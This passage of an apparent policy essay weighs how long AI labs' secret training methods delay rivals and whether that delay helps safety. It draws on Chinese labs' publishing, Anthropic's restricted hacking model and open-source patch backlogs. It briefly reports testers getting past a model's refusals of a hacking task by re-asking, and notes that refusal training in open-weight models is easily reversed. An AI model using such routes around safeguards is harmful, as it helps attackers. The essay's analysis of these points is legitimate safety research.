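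The newsletter could not verify these claims and considers them too simple. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 itself, so "built on" can't mean it only adjusted DeepSeek's weights. Kimi and GLM models have also scored higher than DeepSeek's on some benchmarks, which suggests their developers added a good deal of their own work. But even if DeepSeek supplied only the architecture and the training algorithm, its rivals didn't have to run the experiments needed to find them.

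The same people described a leak that doesn't require any lab to publish. A frontier lab might pay a data company about $10 million for a set of expert examples that the company may not resell for one or two months. Chinese labs then allegedly buy part of the set for $1–2 million. If this is true, a supplier can be the most likely source of a leak even when every lab keeps its methods secret.

### Why they publish, and why they might stop

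Joliot's group had reasons to publish that could also apply to an AI lab, including credit for being first and money for further work. Interconnects argues that Chinese labs began releasing their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. On this account, most of them share OpenAI and Anthropic's goal of building the best model they can, and openness is a way to get there. Publishing methods also helps labs attract researchers, who often care about recognition for their work.

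Political support is more recent. In a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, committed the country's AI industry to open source and to spreading AI worldwide. According to Interconnects, this was the first known public statement on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. Within days, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model Qwen 3.8, although it had previously sold its largest models only as a service.

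A commitment to open source doesn't necessarily cover training methods. A lab could honour it by releasing weights with a short, uninformative report, and DeepSeek has already disclosed less about pretraining over successive releases.

Commercial pressure to withhold methods grows as a lab succeeds. A little-known lab gains attention from a good paper and has few customers to lose. By July 2026, Moonshot had so many customers that it paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3, and a rival that copied its methods could now take some of those customers. Szilard's argument to Fermi applies here too, since OpenAI and Anthropic can read everything Moonshot publishes without revealing their own unpublished work. OpenAI became far more secretive between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

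The Chinese government could also slow publication. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

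The exemption protects methods that labs have already published, but not the first release of a new method. If the final rules require a licence for that release, the government could delay or stop publication by every Chinese lab at once. That would make the labs' decisions much less independent, as in the third row of the table of ten labs. The draft treats open-source work favourably, which suggests that the government doesn't currently intend this.

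### How much secrecy a trailing publisher leaves

Suppose that a lab finds the leader's method *L* months after the leader does and publishes it *h* months later. As before, a follower needs *m* months to find the method unaided or *a* months to absorb it from a paper, so it has the method working after min(*m*, *L* + *h* + *a*) months. If it already has its chips and *a* is smaller than *m*, then

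secrecy delay = min(*m* − *a*, *L* + *h*).

The publishing lab therefore caps the delay at *L* + *h*. In the table, a lab finds the method in month 4 and publishes it immediately.

| Follower (invented figures) | Time to find the method unaided | Time to absorb a paper | Secrecy delay if nobody publishes | Secrecy delay if a lab publishes in month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier lab | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months |
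| Mid-sized company | 12 months | 1 month | 11 months | 4 months |
| Small research group | 36 months | 3 months | 33 months | 4 months |

The publication makes no difference to the rival frontier lab, which has already found the method by itself, but the small group gets the method almost two and a half years earlier. The developers that secrecy would have delayed longest therefore gain the most from open publication. Withholding OpenAI's method of training reasoning models could delay other developers by at most a little over four months from the release of o1-preview, because DeepSeek published its recipe on the day it released R1.

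If DeepSeek stopped publishing, the cap on the delay would rise only until another lab published the method. In the example, if the first lab withheld the method and another published it in month 7, the two slower followers would wait three months longer. An export licence that took two months to obtain would make them wait two months longer, provided no lab outside China published in the meantime.

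The cap applies only to methods that a publishing lab finds. When DeepSeek published R1's recipe, for example, any technique that only OpenAI had found stayed secret. But a lab can publish part of a rival's secret without knowing it, as the Berkeley physicists did with neptunium.

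## Is the delay long enough to matter for safety?

Withholding a training method probably delays other developers by one to four months, according to a rough estimate based on the measured lag and the speed of known leaks. That is enough time to test some finished models, or for a well-staffed company to repair some of its own software. It is far too short for volunteers to fix the open-source programs that much of the internet depends on, or for researchers to learn how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which protects more than withholding a method does, but an open-weight developer came close to the model's hacking ability in less than six months. If AI systems take over more of the research, each month of delay may matter more, but the delay may also be shorter.

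### What the time is for

The time available depends on whom a lab needs to stay ahead of. Software makers have to repair their programs before a powerful hacking model reaches developers who won't restrict it, mostly open-weight developers, who are four to eight months behind. A lab that wants to study its own model for longer before release needs either a lead over its nearest competitor or a rule that makes the competitor wait too. That lead is often only a few weeks.

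The few public figures for how long models are tested before release range from six months for GPT-4 to at most four weeks for the final stage of testing GPT-6 Astra.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation, including a waiting period during which a lab could not use a much stronger new model to improve its future models. The period would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. The waiting period is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without people understanding or intervening.

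Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of such a rule. If labs applied it to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. If American labs followed the rule and Chinese labs didn't, the delay to white-collar automation could use up most or all of an American lead of four to eight months. The loss would be smaller if having fewer new American models to learn from also slowed Chinese labs.

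Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. Anthropic has also postponed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The postponement lasted six weeks, but it counts as only two or three days of delay in Lifland's model because the company's research continued during it. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting helps much less if researchers spend the time finding better training methods, a risk that Anthropic has pointed out, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

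Fixing a software flaw and getting users to update can take up to three months, even when everyone cooperates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Users then have to install the patch. To give them time, whoever finds a flaw by convention keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out.

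Developing safeguards against misuse can take about as long as the delay lasts. Anthropic released Fable 5, with added safeguards, 15 weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks before that release, the company still thought no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this class.

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could take much longer. Lifland thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk from superhuman AI very small, and doubts that a solution is only a year or two away. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and opposes a general pause. If Lifland is right, secrecy could not provide a long enough lead, which is why he favours an international agreement.

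### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 partners used it to search their own software for flaws in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

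| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using a version of the model |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and starts Glasswing |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it in UK AISI's hacking tests |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| July | Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model overall, is still well behind in hacking |
| 29 September | Anthropic announces that open-weight models with similar hacking ability have arrived |
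| 24 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its hacking ability reduced |

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost at once. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had probably trained most of GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so keeping the method secret after that date can have delayed OpenAI very little.

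Open-weight developers took longer. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on hacking in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview by late September.

UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Once an open-weight model catches up, its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Attackers may also pay much less. In UK AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, though V4 Pro didn't get as far. V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

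### What defenders fixed in time

Companies with many engineers made good use of the window. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox and released the corrected version on 21 April, two weeks after the public announcement. It was able to move this quickly because it had begun AI-assisted repairs in February. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that the work took more than 100 developers roughly two months. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month, but most partners haven't published how many they fixed.

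Open-source projects did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629, according to the Anthropic figures that Cornelißen (2026) checked in *Glasswing*. Between those dates, maintainers received more than six new reports for every patch they published.

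In May Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because the 90-day window had only just begun. By late August that window had closed for all the May reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May, only 39% of those flaws had been patched by November. Some of the remaining reports may have been duplicates or mistakes.

A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is therefore the better measure of fixes. Comparing either number with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because Anthropic hadn't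 yet reported most of them to anyone who could fix them. VulnCheck, too, has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells data on software flaws.

The unrepaired flaws may be less dangerous than you would expect from their number. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they checked, but maintainers often disagree about severity. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. But few attackers had a comparable open-weight model before late September, so the low number of attacks up to November is weak evidence about later attacks.

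More time would help maintainers less than more people would. After Anthropic offered open-source projects a free scan in October, pancake, who maintains the program radare2 alone as a hobby, received 372 reports in one email. He found no false alarms among them, and he had already fixed everything an OpenAI security tool found earlier in the year. A stronger model can therefore create a new backlog for a maintainer who has just cleared the last one. By contrast, Anthropic reports that companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

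The window was therefore long enough for Firefox and probably for some of the large partners, but not for open-source software as a whole. This case also makes secrecy about methods look more effective than it is, because Anthropic withheld the model as well. If Anthropic had sold access to Mythos Preview from the start and kept only the training method secret, attackers could have tried to use the model immediately, and rivals could have trained on its outputs. If it had restricted the model but published the method, the window would have lasted until the first careless developer with enough chips trained its own version.

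A follower can also choose not to pass on a dangerous skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing its weights. It is unclear whether this will last, since UK AISI says users can often easily reverse the training that makes open-weight models refuse harmful requests.

### A rough budget for secrecy alone

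The secrecy delay can't exceed either the part of the lag that publishing the method would remove or the time the method takes to reach the follower by the fastest route.

Nobody has measured how much of the lag would remain without secrecy, so the shares in this table are invented. The times for the fastest route have some basis in what happened after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek matched it in mathematics a little over two months later and published a full training recipe a little over four months after the release.

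| Illustrative case | Measured lag | Share that would remain if the method were public | Lag that secrecy could explain | Time for the fastest route | Maximum secrecy delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 months | 75% | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month |
| Middle | 6 months | 50% | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| High | 8 months | 25% | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |

The result depends heavily on the invented shares, and it applies to followers near the frontier. A small research group could wait much longer for a method that nobody publishes. If every route were slow, a single method that compute can't replace could delay even a strong follower by more than four months.

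The next table compares these times with how long each safety task takes. Whether defenders finish in time depends on the whole lag. The secrecy delay is the part of that lag that labs would lose by publishing their methods.

| Task | Time needed | Fits in a lag of 4 to 8 months? | Fits in a secrecy delay of 1 to 4 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | 1 to 6 months | Usually | Sometimes |
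| Amodei's waiting period | 2 to 3 months | Yes | Sometimes |
| Patching one flaw and letting users update | Up to 3 months | Yes | Sometimes |
| Patching the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November | Almost 4 years at the 2026 rate | No | No |
| Solving alignment | Many years, in Lifland's view | No | No |

The four-year figure assumes that maintainers continue to publish about 100 patches a month, as they did between May and November, and that Anthropic reports no new flaws. At that rate, if secrecy added two months, maintainers would publish about 200 more patches, and more than 4,000 flaws would remain unpatched. Testing and waiting periods fit within the lag only if the nearest American competitor waits too.

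### Are a few months worth protecting?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that algorithmic secrets could be decisive in the competition between the United States and China. His argument is strongest for many secrets kept together. If they made a leader's training a hundred times more efficient, a follower whose effective compute grew tenfold a year would need two years to make up the difference. That would allow time for far more safety work than any delay in the budget above.

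Events since then count against Aschenbrenner. Training models to reason was probably the most valuable secret of that year, and DeepSeek published a working recipe within months. But he was also calling for much stricter security than the labs had, and they haven't adopted it, so the leaks of the past two years show how long loosely guarded secrets last. Tighter security wouldn't stop other developers from rediscovering a method, which becomes much easier once a lab sells a model that shows what is possible. To get a lead of two years, a lab might also have to keep its best models to itself.

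A long lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI that depend on whether a leading developer will use its lead to work on safety instead of to stay ahead. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Holding back Mythos Preview from the public is the clearest recent example. But a lab that is two months ahead and spends both months on safety has no lead left, and a less careful competitor may then pass it. Greenblatt's approach therefore works better with a larger lead or with a rule that binds competitors, such as Amodei's waiting period.

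Nathan Lambert argues that the lag is too short to rely on. In July he wrote on Interconnects that whether open-weight models are three, six or nine months behind, "that is still a very short timeline". He expects them to reach every important level of capability eventually, and worries that heavy regulation would lead much of the world to think it no longer needed to prepare. He also thought releasing Mythos's weights then would have done relatively little harm, though he admitted there was little public evidence on hacking ability.

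The best reply to Lambert is that even a short delay helps people who can act before it ends. Hundreds of millions of people would have been less safe if attackers had been able to use Mythos Preview before Mozilla fixed Firefox. Each new model can also bring another delay, giving defenders another chance to act first. Lambert accepts part of this, since he calls the gap a natural buffer and wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead. He and supporters of secrecy disagree mainly about whether to put effort into lengthening the buffer or strengthening society's defences. The open-source backlog is a reason to focus on defences, because paying more people to write patches would probably achieve more than adding two months to the delay.

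### What secrecy costs outside researchers

Secrecy also slows safety work outside the labs. Some of that work requires a model's weights, including part of UK AISI's research on looking inside models. Outsiders who can't see a lab's data may be unable to check its claims. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust its account of Mythos Preview without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but without them outsiders can't judge how much the restriction achieved.

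Labs can disclose useful information about how well their training works without revealing how to reproduce it. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own record.

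Methods that improve both safety and performance are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model more useful and helps it refuse harmful requests. If a lab withholds such a method, careless developers may release models that are less capable but also less safe. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends partly on publishing safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them.

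### If AI systems do the research

The value of a month's delay depends on how fast AI is improving, and at least one kind of progress appears to have sped up sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses OpenAI's pretraining data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in four months as it previously did in 28.

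This doesn't mean that a four-month lead is now worth seven times as much. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's capability a great deal. For example, according to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and another capability index show no break in trend like the one in the loss data. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

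Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In that case, much of the jump would be a one-off. There is better evidence that AI already makes individual researchers faster. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. From that figure and standard economic assumptions, Thomas Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, according to METR's *Notes*. Pachocki expects that a burst of new training methods, partly found by AI, could begin as early as 2027.

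Faster research shortens the secrecy delay but lets the leader make more progress in each month of it. Suppose a follower would take *m* months to rediscover a method at today's pace. If AI makes the leader's research *s* times as fast and the follower's *f* times as fast, the follower takes *m*/*f* months. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would in *s* × *m*/*f* months today. The table uses six months for *m*, an invented figure.

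| Speed of the leader's research | Speed of the follower's research | Time until the follower finds the method | Leader's progress in that time, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 6 months | 6 |
| 4× | 4× | 1.5 months | 6 |
| 4× | 2× | 3 months | 12 |
| 4× | 1× | 6 months | 24 |

If only the leader speeds up, its secret lasts as long as before, but the leader makes four times as much progress in that time. This is most likely when the leader keeps its best AI research model inside the company. Selling that model would speed up followers too, as would releasing a good open-weight model. In practice, the delays would shrink less than the table shows, because training runs and chip deliveries don't speed up in proportion to research.

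If the leader and the follower both speed up fourfold, the leader stays just as far ahead in capability, but defenders have about six weeks instead of six months before the follower reaches the leader's current level. Open-source maintainers working at their 2026 rate would publish about 600 patches in six months but 150 in six weeks. To publish 600 in six weeks, they would need much more help from AI or many more people.
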